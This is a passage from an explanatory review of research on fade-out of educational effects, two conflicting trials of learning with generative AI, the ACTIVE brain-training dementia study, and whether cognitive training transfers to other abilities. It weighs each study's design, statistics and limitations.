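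The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations at the end of the programme, 0.21 after 6 to 12 months and 0.07 after one to two years. To forecast an effect 6 to 12 months later, Watts and colleagues suggest multiplying the initial effect by 0.46 and adding 0.06. An initial effect of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.20, while one of 0.10 would hardly change. The 0.06 represents benefits through routes the first test did not measure. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, by Hart, Bailey and colleagues, also found that larger initial effects faded more, for both kinds of skill.

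Watts and colleagues found that knowing a programme's length, the children's ages, the skills it taught and whether it involved parents barely improved the forecast of its later effects. They found no type of programme whose effects fully persisted. Of 199 effects that started above 0.20, only 37 had not shrunk within a year.

Chance probably explains some of this shrinkage. Effects picked for their size tend to be less extreme when measured again, as do the scores of people picked for doing badly on a first test. The studies with the longest follow-ups also had larger effects to begin with, which suggests that researchers are more willing to keep following a promising result. But fade-out appears in other collections of studies too. *Timing Matters*, a review of reading research, cites an analysis in which the average effect of reading programmes fell from 0.37 to 0.22 over about 11 months.

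Effects can last after an intervention ends. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* classed only 10% of the differences between treated and untreated families as fading after the training ended. This may be because parents keep using the new ways of responding to their child every day, which in effect continues the treatment.

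### Why control groups catch up

An effect can fade out because the control group catches up, even if the treated group forgets nothing. Children who learn their letters in a preschool programme still know them at seven, but by then the control group has learned them too. *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, an analysis of 677 effects from 42 studies of mathematics and reading, found support for this kind of catching up and no robust evidence against it.

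The Education Next article *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* argues that once the untreated children's scores catch up, the treated children are no better at that skill than they would have been without the programme. The article, by the team behind the 87-trial analysis, rejects the view of some people in early education that catching up is good news because the children who missed out get there in the end.

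Control groups catching up cannot fully explain fade-out. In a study of programmes that raised children's IQ, Protzko found that the treated children's age-adjusted scores fell afterwards, while the control group's did not rise. Fade-out also occurs in studies of adults, where the control group has no reason to be learning the skill. Good schools do not reliably preserve early gains either. Education Next cites one study in which the effects of Head Start, an American preschool programme, lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools. But in another, the benefit of having an effective teacher faded just as much when the next year's teacher was also effective.

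If people who practise alone do better on the test in a chatbot experiment, the control group received the useful programme and the former chatbot users have to catch up. Under the forecasting rule, the control group's 0.20 advantage in Liu's second experiment would shrink to about 0.15 after 6 to 12 months. That estimate is probably too high, since the rule comes from programmes that lasted months and Liu's participants practised for about ten minutes.

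But the chatbot users can only catch up if they meet the material again and do the work themselves. A student who does next term's homework with the same chatbot may not catch up, and an accountant whose skills have declined has no teacher to go over the topic again. Fade-out rates measured in schoolchildren therefore probably overstate how quickly such people would recover.

Other effects can also last after an effect on test scores fades. The best-known case is Perry Preschool, a programme for disadvantaged children in Michigan in the 1960s. Its effect on IQ almost disappeared within a few years, yet as adults the participants earned more and committed fewer crimes than the control group. Researchers call this a sleeper effect, but the term exaggerates the fading, because the participants kept doing better on school achievement tests throughout childhood. Perry's results are also unusual.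 Across 29 programmes with data on adults, the average effect in adulthood was only about 0.05 standard deviations.

### Two AI trials with opposite results

Few experiments on generative AI include a delayed test, and two that do seem to contradict each other. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI learned more and were still ahead a week later. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui found that students who had used ChatGPT knew less after 45 days than those who had not.

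#### A week after 35 minutes with AI

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into computer labs. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half, chosen at random, could use any generative AI and received a ChatGPT account, which two thirds of them used. The others could search the web. Everyone then answered five questions without help. A week later, 204 of the students came back, not knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, also without help.

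In the first test, the group without AI got 56.3% right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the group without AI got 49.5% right, and earlier access to AI added 5.1 points. Both groups had forgotten some of the material, but most of the gap remained.

How much of the gain remained after a week depends on the units. In percentage points, about a quarter of it disappeared. In standard deviations, the gain was 0.27 both times, because scores were less spread out on the second, longer test. Neither figure shows precisely how much of the gain lasted, since the true effect after a week could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.50 standard deviations.

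About 17% of the AI group cheated on the first session's test, compared with 5% of the others, which makes the first result harder to interpret. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about 2.2 points of the 6.7-point immediate gain. Subtracting those points leaves a gain of 4.5, slightly smaller than the gain a week later, so the adjusted results show no sign of fading.

Contractor and Reyes also report that essays written with AI were not clearly better than the control group's, but that a week later graders rated the former AI users' unaided essays significantly higher for style and relevance. This may not be a delayed effect. The AI group's essays may have been slightly better all along, since their advantage in overall quality was similar both times, at 0.17 standard deviations with AI and 0.20 a week later. Neither figure was significant.

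#### Explaining or doing the work

Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the chat logs to see whether the kind of use mattered. The model classified 49% of users as "augmentation" users, who mostly asked for explanations, and 32% as "automation" users, who had the AI do the work. The table shows each group's advantage over students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | With AI or straight after | A week later, no AI |
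|---|---|---|
| Essay quality, automation users | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Essay quality, augmentation users | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge test, automation users | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Knowledge test, augmentation users | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The automation users' better essays were evidently the AI's work, since the advantage disappeared once they no longer had the AI. Contractor and Reyes conclude that augmentation produces lasting gains and automation does not. The knowledge test gives little support for that, because both groups lost about 0.15 and both still led the control group on average, though neither lead was statistically significant by then. The groups were also small (roughly 35 and 23 people), and the students chose how to use the AI.

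After the second test, students estimated how much AI had helped them, or would have helped if they'd had it. Those who had worked without AI greatly overestimated the benefit, while those who had used it estimated 3.8 percentage points on average, close to the measured 5.1. Contractor and Reyes think the students who used AI had learned the size of the benefit from experience. That may be true, but these students underestimated their own scores by about 14 points, so they weren't good judges of their performance overall. Many of them also said AI had made no difference, and answers of zero will bring an average close to any small effect.

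#### Forty-five days after a presentation

Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation about artificial intelligence with or without ChatGPT. The students had two weeks and worked in their own time. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited them to a session without saying what it was for and gave them a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

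| | Contractor and Reyes | Barcaui |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read about a topic and write an essay | Prepare a ten-minute talk |
| Study time | Up to 35 minutes; about 33 in both groups | Two weeks; 3.2 hours with ChatGPT, 5.8 without |
| Permitted AI | Any, with a GPT-4o account provided | ChatGPT with GPT-4 |
| Control group | Web search and a library website, with supervision | Web search, library and textbooks, without supervision |
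| Reason to learn | Lottery tickets for correct answers | None beyond the talk, which nobody graded |
| Delay | 7 days | About 45 days |
| Took the last test | 204 of 211 | 85 of 120 |
| Effect on the last test | +0.27 SD | −0.68 SD |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the two confidence intervals are far apart. The control groups don't explain much of it either, because both could search the web. If some of Barcaui's control group secretly used ChatGPT, the measured harm is probably smaller than the true harm.

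Losing 35 of 120 students is a serious weakness, even though similar numbers left each group, but it probably did not create the gap in scores. The missing ChatGPT users would have had to score about 26 points higher than the missing controls for the two groups to come out equal.

The difference between the two results is most likely due to study time. In the Middlebury labs, both groups worked for almost the whole 35 minutes, with little else to do. Barcaui's students could stop when their talk was ready, and those with ChatGPT reported spending little more than half as long as those without it. Contractor and Reyes say their result concerns learning per unit of time, and they warn that many students use AI to save time. Both results could therefore be right. If learning rises in proportion to study time, students would have to learn about 80% more per hour with ChatGPT than without it to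 make up for the hours Barcaui's students saved.

Barcaui argues that study time explains only part of the gap between the groups, because 6.5 percentage points remained after adjusting for it. That adjustment is hard to trust because it compares the groups at about 4.5 hours of study, which was unusually long for a ChatGPT user and unusually short for anyone else. People who studied for about that long may have differed from the rest of their group in ability or interest. The study times are also self-reported, and the published test statistic for the difference between them (4.92) doesn't match the published averages and standard deviations, which imply about 10.9.

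The two tasks also gave students different reasons to use AI. The Middlebury students knew that a test was coming and could win money for correct answers. Barcaui's students only had to produce a talk, and a chatbot can do most of that. Barcaui kept no record of how students used ChatGPT, so we can't tell how many had it produce most of theirs.

Ability might also matter. At Middlebury, a selective college, AI access hardly helped the quarter of students with the lowest grades or admission-test scores, and most of the gains went to the other students. Barcaui's students may have been less prepared than Middlebury's to learn from a chatbot, but there are no comparable scores to check this.

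The longer delay is another possible explanation, if people forget what they learned with AI more quickly. Barcaui claims that they do and shows two forgetting curves, but nobody tested these students at the end of the two weeks. The curves start both groups at 100% and connect that point to each group's score on day 45. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten faster, or it may have learned less and forgotten at the same rate. At Middlebury, scores fell over the week by about 8 points in the AI group and 7 in the other, which is no real sign of faster forgetting.

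It is also unclear how much of Barcaui's test covered material a student had researched. Each student presented one topic, and the questions came evenly from the whole set, but Barcaui writes elsewhere that all participants studied the same set. If most of the test covered other people's topics, the scores reflect how well students listened to classmates' talks as well as how well they remembered their own work.

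A single trial could test the main explanation. Half of each group would study for a fixed period and the other half would stop when they liked, with everyone tested on the last day, a week later and after 45 days. If AI improved scores when study time was fixed but lowered them when people chose when to stop, the problem would be how much people study rather than what AI does to memory.

### Dementia diagnoses 20 years after ACTIVE

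Longer follow-ups have their own problems, as the brain-training trial ACTIVE shows. Between 1998 and 1999, its researchers recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a passive control group. In speed training, people found objects on a screen while attending to something else, and the program got harder as they improved. Each kind of training took up to ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks.

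Ten years after training, the speed and reasoning groups were still better at the skills they had practised, but the memory group was not. Coe, Miller and colleagues, in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (2026), then looked at whether training had delayed dementia, which matters much more to most people.

The researchers linked the trial to claims records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, so they didn't have to find the participants again. The records show diagnoses even for people who had stopped answering the trial's letters. This greatly reduces the problem of dropout but doesn't remove it, because 725 people had private Medicare plans with incomplete records and had to be left out. The analysis covered 2,021 of the original participants.

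#### What a hazard ratio means

Coe and colleagues report their results as hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which people who don't yet have a diagnosis receive one, and a hazard ratio divides one group's rate by another's. Suppose in a given year 40 of every 1,000 undiagnosed people in the control group receive a dementia diagnosis, compared with 30 of every 1,000 in a trained group. The hazard ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. A single ratio for 20 years is a kind of average over that period.

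Researchers use rates because people leave the study at different times. In this study, 77% of participants died during the follow-up, and someone who died at 75 without dementia might have developed it had they lived to 90. A hazard ratio of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that 25% fewer people ever get a diagnosis.

| Group | Ever diagnosed | Hazard ratio against the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
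| Control | 48.7% | – |
| Everyone assigned to memory training | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Everyone assigned to reasoning training | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Everyone assigned to speed training | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with booster sessions | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training without booster sessions | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

The three groups in the middle rows contain everyone assigned to each kind of training, and none differed significantly from the control group. All three ratios were a little below 1, so there may be a modest benefit or none. The publicity, including NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026), was based on the ratio of 0.75 for people who had booster sessions.

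#### Who got the booster sessions

The boosters were up to four extra sessions about a year after the training and up to four more two years later. The researchers offered them only to a random selection of people who had completed at least eight of the original ten sessions. The booster group therefore excluded people who fell ill or lost interest in the first few weeks, while the control group, which had no sessions to miss, still included such people.

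Across the three kinds of training, 51.9% of the people who did not complete eight sessions later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43.4% of those who did. Comparing only the people who completed the training with the whole control group therefore makes training look better than it is, much as the exclusion rule in Liu's first experiment made the people who had practised alone look better.

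But selection doesn't explain the whole pattern, because people who completed the speed training and got no boosters had met the same requirement, and their hazard ratio was 1.01.

Boosters were assigned at random among people who completed the speed training, so the fair test is to compare those who got boosters with those who didn't. The hazard ratio in this comparison was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.00). It was 0.95 for memory training and 0.91 for reasoning training, neither close to significant. The best evidence for speed boosters is therefore a borderline result from one of three comparisons.

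#### The missing line in the plan

A preregistration is a public statement of how researchers plan to analyse their data, which makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. This study's preregistration didn't mention boosters. Coe and colleagues say they left them out by accident and that boosters had been an integral part of the trial from the start, as its design diagram and earlier publications show.

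That is good evidence against the suspicion that they invented the booster groups after seeing the results. But it doesn't show that they always meant to rest their main conclusion on one booster group out of three. Albert, one of the researchers, told Healio (2026) that the trial began as a test of whether training helped people stay independent, and that the investigators decided afterwards to look at dementia.

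Coe and colleagues also acknowledge that a trial with so many publications can produce false positives, but consider the risk low because this was the first analysis to use Medicare claims. This is less convincing, because new data don't protect against chance when researchers make several comparisons within the same paper. Coe and colleagues compared six groups with the controls, three with boosters and three without. The confidence interval around 0.75 implies a p-value of about 0.02, while a standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

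Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, made similar criticisms in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. He said the only valid randomised comparisons were those between the three full training groups and the control group. This is slightly overstated because boosters were also assigned at random, but the randomised booster comparison is too weak to support the headline. Richardson, of the research organisation Cochrane, pointed out that the interval around 0.75 is compatible with a risk reduction of 5% to 41%. Kohlhaas, of Alzheimer's Research UK, noted that the diagnoses came from health records rather than specialist testing, so the study cannot show whether training affected the diseases that cause dementia.

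Ball, one of the researchers, owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed training. Ball did not do the statistical analysis, but the financial interest is another reason to want an independent replication.

People who had only the initial speed training did no better than the control group, so the trial doesn't show that a few weeks of training protect people for 20 years. If the booster result is real, the benefit would have come from returning to the exercises one and three years later. A new trial could settle whether it is real by specifying in advance that its main comparison will be dementia diagnoses between people given boosted speed training and a control group. But a trial started now would not have a follow-up as long as this one until the 2040s.

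## Whether effects spread to other abilities

Liu's volunteers did worse at fractions after practising with GPT-5. Most adults could live with that loss, even for years, unless it also made them worse at following an argument or planning a budget. Psychologists call this kind of spread far transfer. They have mostly studied whether gains spread, by training people on one task and checking whether they improve on others.

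### People trained to remember sequences

Memory for sequences is a good test case because people can improve at it so much. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported on a man known as S.F., who could at first repeat back seven digits in order. After about six months of practice he could repeat 38, and a year later 70. Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, explain that S.F. was a long-distance runner who learned to turn groups of digits into running times he already knew. He eventually reached 79 digits but could still remember only seven letters.

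Norris and colleagues then ran an experiment with 80 adults in four groups. One group practised remembering digits shown on a screen, another practised remembering the order in which circles lit up, and a third practised spotting changes of colour. The fourth did no training. After 20 sessions, the digit group had improved at remembering digits on a screen, but not digits read aloud or letters on a screen. The colour group did improve at a task it had not practised, spotting changes in the angle of lines.

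Norris and colleagues suggest that training carries over when an unfamiliar task forces people to work out a new routine they can reuse in other tasks. Remembering digits needs no new routine because people do it all the time. But with only 20 people in each group, the study had little more than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so training with digits may still have improved memory for letters somewhat.

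The bigger hope was that memory training would improve reasoning. People with good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also tend to do well on reasoning tests. But this doesn't mean that training one will improve the other. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic too, but we wouldn't expect learning new words to improve their arithmetic.

Ripp, Emch and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, tested whether training working memory improves other abilities, using a standard exercise, the n-back task. People watch a series of letters or shapes and press a key when the current one matches the one shown n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, T, K, they press at the second K. For eight weeks, 28 people aged 50 to 64 practised a version that got harder as they improved, while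 27 others did a version that stayed easy. The first group did no better than the second on tests of memory, attention or reasoning, and brain scans showed no difference either. An experiment of this size would probably miss a small effect.

Pooled results are more informative. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* analyses 87 studies of working-memory training. The training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks almost identical to those practised, and by about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks. Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, found a similar gain in working memory, 0.34, whether people had trained with memory tasks, video games, exercise or mindfulness. But in the 87 studies, the average gain on tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and arithmetic was below 0.1, so there is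 little sign that memory training helps people reason better.

### How far is "far"?

The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found the same limits in 1901. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, until their estimates were good. When the same people then estimated the areas of other shapes, nearly all had improved less than they had with rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only when two tasks have elements in common. For instance, someone who learns that they always guess too low can correct for it with triangles as well as rectangles.

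They also allowed that practice might leave people no better at a new task but able to learn it faster. They did not test this possibility, which became important a century later.

Researchers cannot tell from "elements in common" how far apart two tasks are. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci tried to make distance more precise by dividing it into nine dimensions. Three concern what a person carries over: how general the skill is; whether researchers look for improvement in speed, accuracy or approach; and whether the person has to remember the right method without a prompt. The other six concern the setting: the subject, place, time since learning, purpose, medium (such as speech or writing), and whether the person is alone or with others.

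Barnett and Ceci thought it a mistake to look for a single effect size for far transfer, because the term can refer to a change of subject or a change of setting. For example, a student who learns algebra with a chatbot at home might use the same mathematics a year later in a shop, working out aloud with a friend which phone contract is cheaper. The subject is the same, but almost everything about the setting has changed. If the student instead solved a logic puzzle on the same screen a minute after the algebra, the subject would be new and the setting familiar. Most of the AI experiments described so far, including Liu's, changed very little about the setting.

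### Why one test cannot stand for an ability

Researchers often measure reasoning with Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. A person's score depends on their reasoning, but also on luck, familiarity with such patterns and any tricks they know for solving them. Training that teaches a trick will raise the score without improving reasoning.

A better approach is to give several tests that have little in common except the ability in question, such as visual patterns, number series and verbal analogies. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A statistical model uses these correlations to estimate what the tests share, called a latent factor. A test's loading is how strongly its scores reflect the factor. If the factor rises by half a standard deviation, scores on a test with a loading of 0.8 should rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 standard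 deviations.

The invented loadings and gains below show why this helps.

| Test | Loading | Gain if reasoning improves by 0.5 SD | Gain if people only learn a trick for patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual patterns | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Verbal analogies | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |

Anyone who used only the first test would report a gain of 0.40 in both cases. Averaging the three tests is better, but the trick would still produce an average gain of 0.13, which looks like a slight improvement in reasoning. Researchers can use a latent factor to check whether the gains are proportional to the tests' loadings or come from one test.

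The usual objections are that long test batteries tire people and that the method needs large samples. Gobet and Sala answer that a study can focus on one or two abilities and that several laboratories can recruit participants together.

The COGITO study in Germany shows how much the choice of measure matters. According to *Hundred days of cognitive training enhance broad cognitive abilities in adulthood*, 101 younger and 103 older adults practised 12 tests of speed and memory in over 100 daily one-hour sessions. Both age groups improved on broad abilities and on individual tests they had not practised. But *Multi-domain training in healthy old age* reports that the older adults' medium-sized gain in reasoning was on a single test, and that their gain on a latent factor was small and in working memory.

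The younger adults did better. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *Younger adults show long-term effects of cognitive training on broad cognitive abilities*, found effects that lasted two years. This is some of the best evidence that a lot of varied practice can have broad effects. Its main weakness is that COGITO had only a passive control group, so expectations and attention from the researchers may explain some of the gain.

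### The case that far transfer is close to zero

Gobet and Sala think that passive control groups and unpublished null results explain nearly all reported far transfer. They compared average effects across all available studies with averages, corrected for publication bias, from studies that had an active control group.

| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|
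| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Even the uncorrected effects are small. Some of the corrected ones are based on very few samples, notably those for chess (three) and video games for older adults (four).

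Supporters of training often reply that results vary, so some programmes must work even if the average one doesn't. Gobet and Sala answer with an example from a statistics book, in which a computer generated the results of 30 made-up studies from one true correlation of 0.33. The studies were presented as research on the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, and their correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. Because the samples were small, the results also showed accidental patterns. For example, 83% of the studies in large organisations found a significant link, compared with 50% of those in small ones.

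Gobet and Sala estimated how much the results of training studies vary beyond what chance would produce, and found hardly any such variation. They conclude that no type of training is better than another and that far transfer does not exist. The second claim is a little too strong. For action games, their estimate of this variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.1, which would allow the true effects of different programmes to range from about −0.2 to 0.2. A good programme could therefore have a small benefit, though much smaller than companies have advertised.

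### Action games and faster learning

Bavelier and Green (2024), in *Learning and Transfer*, defend an exception. They argue that action games, mostly first- and third-person shooters, improve attentional control, which is the ability to focus on what a task requires, ignore distractions and switch focus when the task changes. This would help little on the first attempt at an unfamiliar task, because people don't yet know what to look for, but they should then learn the task faster. They call this "learning to learn", and it is essentially the possibility that Thorndike and Woodworth left open.

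To test it, their team assigned people to play either action games or slower games for 45 hours over about three months. Everyone then spent several sessions learning two new tasks, judging faint visual patterns and doing a version of the n-back task. The action players learned both tasks faster, and a preregistered repeat of the experiment supported the result.

If training speeds up learning, researchers who take a single average from a short test could easily miss it. This is a serious reply to Gobet and Sala, because a pooled average of such tests would not show it either. However, Bavelier and Green also now attribute some gains on short tests, which they once described as immediate transfer, to faster learning during the test. Their theory can therefore accommodate either a gain or no gain on a short test, and only studies that track learning over several sessions can challenge it.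 Bavelier and Green know of no other long training study that has done this.

They also describe a school experiment in which 160 Italian-speaking children spent 12 hours over six weeks on either an action-style game or Scratch, an educational game. The action group's reading improved more in both speed and accuracy, and this advantage remained six months later. Their marks in Italian improved too, but only 12 to 18 months after the training.

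Gobet and Sala are sceptical of the wider evidence because Bavelier and Green have reported much larger effects from action games than other laboratories have. They attribute the difference mainly to results that the original papers left out or wrongly presented as coming from separate samples, and note that Bavelier and Green later published several corrections.

Bavelier and Green cite a pooled effect of 0.30 to 0.35 for action games, while Gobet and Sala put it at −0.01. Some of that gap probably comes from which studies and outcomes each side includes. Bavelier and Green are mainly interested in attention, vision and spatial skills, and they acknowledge that few studies have found benefits for planning or reasoning. Even if they are right about attention, action games probably don't improve people's ability to follow an argument.

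### A school trial whose effects grew

The most surprising evidence that effects spread to other abilities comes from a trial of memory training in primary schools in Mainz, Germany. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes, with 572 children mostly aged six or seven, to either memory training or their usual lessons. In the 15 training classes, adaptive memory exercises replaced one lesson a day for 25 school days. The other classes' usual lessons were mostly German and mathematics.

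| Outcome, difference in SD units | 4–5 weeks after training | 6 months | 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Raven's matrices | Not significant | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Resisting a wrong impulse (fewer errors) | Not significant | Not significant | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Three years later, children from the training classes were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school, the main route to university in Germany.

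Berger and colleagues explain the growth with an idea from economics called self-productivity: the skills a child already has make it easier to learn new ones. Better working memory might help a child understand a lesson on shapes, and that lesson would then help with the next. The gain would be narrow at first and broaden over the following year, even though the memory exercises never trained geometry.

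The trial has several strengths. The children thought the exercises were an ordinary part of school, so they had less reason to expect special benefits than laboratory volunteers do. The testers didn't know which classes had trained, and only about 7% of the children had dropped out after a year. The trained children also made their gains despite missing 25 lessons.

There are also good reasons for caution. Berger and colleagues used a single test for most skills. They cite an estimate that only 64% of the variation in Raven scores reflects general fluid intelligence, so the gain on that test could be narrower than it looks. The gain also stops being statistically significant under their strictest correction for testing many outcomes. Teachers knew which classes had trained and usually stayed with them for four years, and the researchers accept that the training may have changed how teachers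 behaved.

The school-track result covers 393 of the 572 children, though similar shares of both groups were missing. Allowing for the small number of classes, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 percentage points. In the control group, children whose mothers had a university degree were 32 points more likely to enter the academic track than other children. It's hard to believe that 25 half-hour sessions raised children's chances by half that much, so the true effect is probably well below 16 points. Berger and colleagues say they were also surprised by the size of the effects on geometry and other skills.

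### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement arises from when people are tested. If Berger's team had stopped after the first round, they would have reported that memory training improved memory and nothing else, which would have been consistent with Gobet and Sala's averages. Most studies of memory training stop within a few months, so an average of their results can't rule out an effect that takes a year to appear.

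But the Mainz effects grew after the programme ended, whereas Watts and colleagues found that the benefits of most programmes shrink. Such an unusual pattern in one trial could reflect something real about young children, or it could be due to chance. An independent team could find out by repeating the trial with an active control group, three or more tests of each ability and another follow-up after three years.

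For adults, the evidence favours Gobet and Sala. Adults have no equivalent of the first year of school, when each lesson builds on the last. Across 27 samples of adults, the corrected average effect of working-memory training on other abilities is zero. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 older adults were assigned to a brain-training app or an active control for three months. Those with the app improved on every task it trained but on none of the other tests.

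### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Very few researchers have tested whether using AI affects abilities beyond the tasks people use it for. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) asked 30 adults to do eight activities over four weeks, including a crossword, arithmetic problems, trivia and brainstorming. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked. Before and after, everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without ChatGPT: spotting what is missing from a picture, mental arithmetic, explaining what two words have in common, and vocabulary.

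People with ChatGPT did much better on several activities, with reported advantages of 1.25 standard deviations on the crossword and 1.45 on trivia. They had no clear advantage in brainstorming or riddles. On the intelligence tests, the two groups' scores changed by similar amounts. Both groups improved on the pictures and arithmetic, probably because they had seen the questions before.

Benítez and colleagues conclude that AI "optimizes how we perform, not how we think", but their study of 30 people is too small to support this. With 15 people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. Adjusting for scores on the first test makes the comparison more precise, but even with a very consistent test, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be about 0.6 standard deviations. The losses in most of the earlier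 AI experiments were smaller than this. The researchers also kept no record of what people asked ChatGPT, and the groups spent different amounts of time on the activities.

The result is also weak evidence about harm for another reason. The control group did the same crosswords and riddles without ChatGPT, and if brain training is any guide, a few hours of this would not have improved their general abilities. In that case, the people with ChatGPT missed no general benefit. A study can detect missed learning only with a test on which practice would have improved the control group's scores.

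### Whether a harm can stay narrow and still add up

If the benefits of training don't spread to other abilities, the harm AI does by causing people to miss learning mostly won't either. Ten minutes of fractions would not have made Liu's control group better at reasoning, so missing that practice can't have made the AI group worse at it. The chatbot users' poor results on fractions are therefore little reason to think that their reasoning has suffered.

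The inference is weaker when people stop doing something they have done for years. Training studies add a few dozen hours of practice to a lifetime of ordinary thinking, so they don't show what happens when someone gives up much of that thinking. Extra vitamin C does little for a well-fed person, but having none causes scurvy. Reasoning might depend on everyday use in the same way. If so, extra exercises would add nothing, but years of disuse would do damage. There is no good evidence for this yet, but the training studies can't rule it out.

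Gobet and Sala also argue that if training helps some participants but the average effect is zero, it must harm others, and they ask why it would. That is a fair question about memory exercises, which only take up time. An AI that takes over a task could cause harm because the person loses practice.

#### Many narrow losses

A person's abilities could decline broadly without far transfer. A calculator replaces one kind of mental work, whereas someone might use a chatbot for arithmetic, letters, summaries, travel plans and disputes with a landlord. If each of these skills declined a little through disuse, the person would be worse at most things, even if no loss had spread from one skill to another.

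Suppose we test 20 skills. If AI use lowers one of them by 0.3 standard deviations, the average across all 20 falls by 0.015, which no study would detect. If it lowers 16 of them by the same amount, the average falls by 0.24. People's averages vary less than their scores on single skills, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out, so this fall is larger relative to the differences between people's averages. If the skills correlate at 0.3 with one another, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.58, and the fall is 0.24 / 0.58, or about 0.4 standard deviations. On a broad set of tests, this could look very much like a decline in general intelligence.

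This argument is about what could happen, and several of its assumptions may be wrong. People who use a chatbot for a letter still decide what they want to say, and they may keep enough practice to maintain the skill. Some will use the time they save to get better at something else. An adult might also lose speed but recover it within a week of needing the skill again. The studies of fractions, essays and programming can't simply be combined, because they tested different people, mostly for a single session.

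In children, narrow losses might also spread over time, as in the example of long division and polynomials. This would be the opposite of the growth seen in Mainz.

#### Persistence as another route

Persistence could spread more easily than a skill because people need it for almost any hard task. Someone who gets into the habit of giving up on fractions after 30 seconds might start doing the same with tax forms. This would resemble Bavelier and Green's theory of attention, in which games change how people approach new tasks without teaching them the content. But Liu's evidence for a loss of persistence was mixed, and each experiment tested people on the kind of problem they had just practised.

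A long-term study could tell these possibilities apart by including tasks that people still do without AI. The table shows what we would expect under each one for someone who has used a chatbot for years.

| Unaided task | If general reasoning has declined | If many separate skills have declined | If persistence has declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning task of a kind they usually give to AI | Worse | Worse | No change |
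| Short reasoning task of a kind they still do themselves | Worse | No change | No change |
| Long, hard task of a kind they still do themselves | Worse | No change | Worse |

These differences affect how people could recover. Someone whose skills have declined separately would have to practise each one again, because getting better at mental arithmetic would not improve their writing. Someone who has only become impatient still has the skills and may just need to get used to slow work.

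A short, inexpensive experiment could test the persistence prediction. After participants spend ten minutes solving fraction problems with or without an AI, researchers could give them all anagrams, some of them impossible, and time how long each person tries before giving up.

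## Evidence from months and years of everyday use

The most direct way to find out how years of chatbot use affect people would be to assign half of a large group to use a chatbot and the other half to avoid them until, say, 2035. Few people would agree to this, and fewer would stick to it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Chatbots would also change so much by 2035 that the results might describe products nobody used any more.

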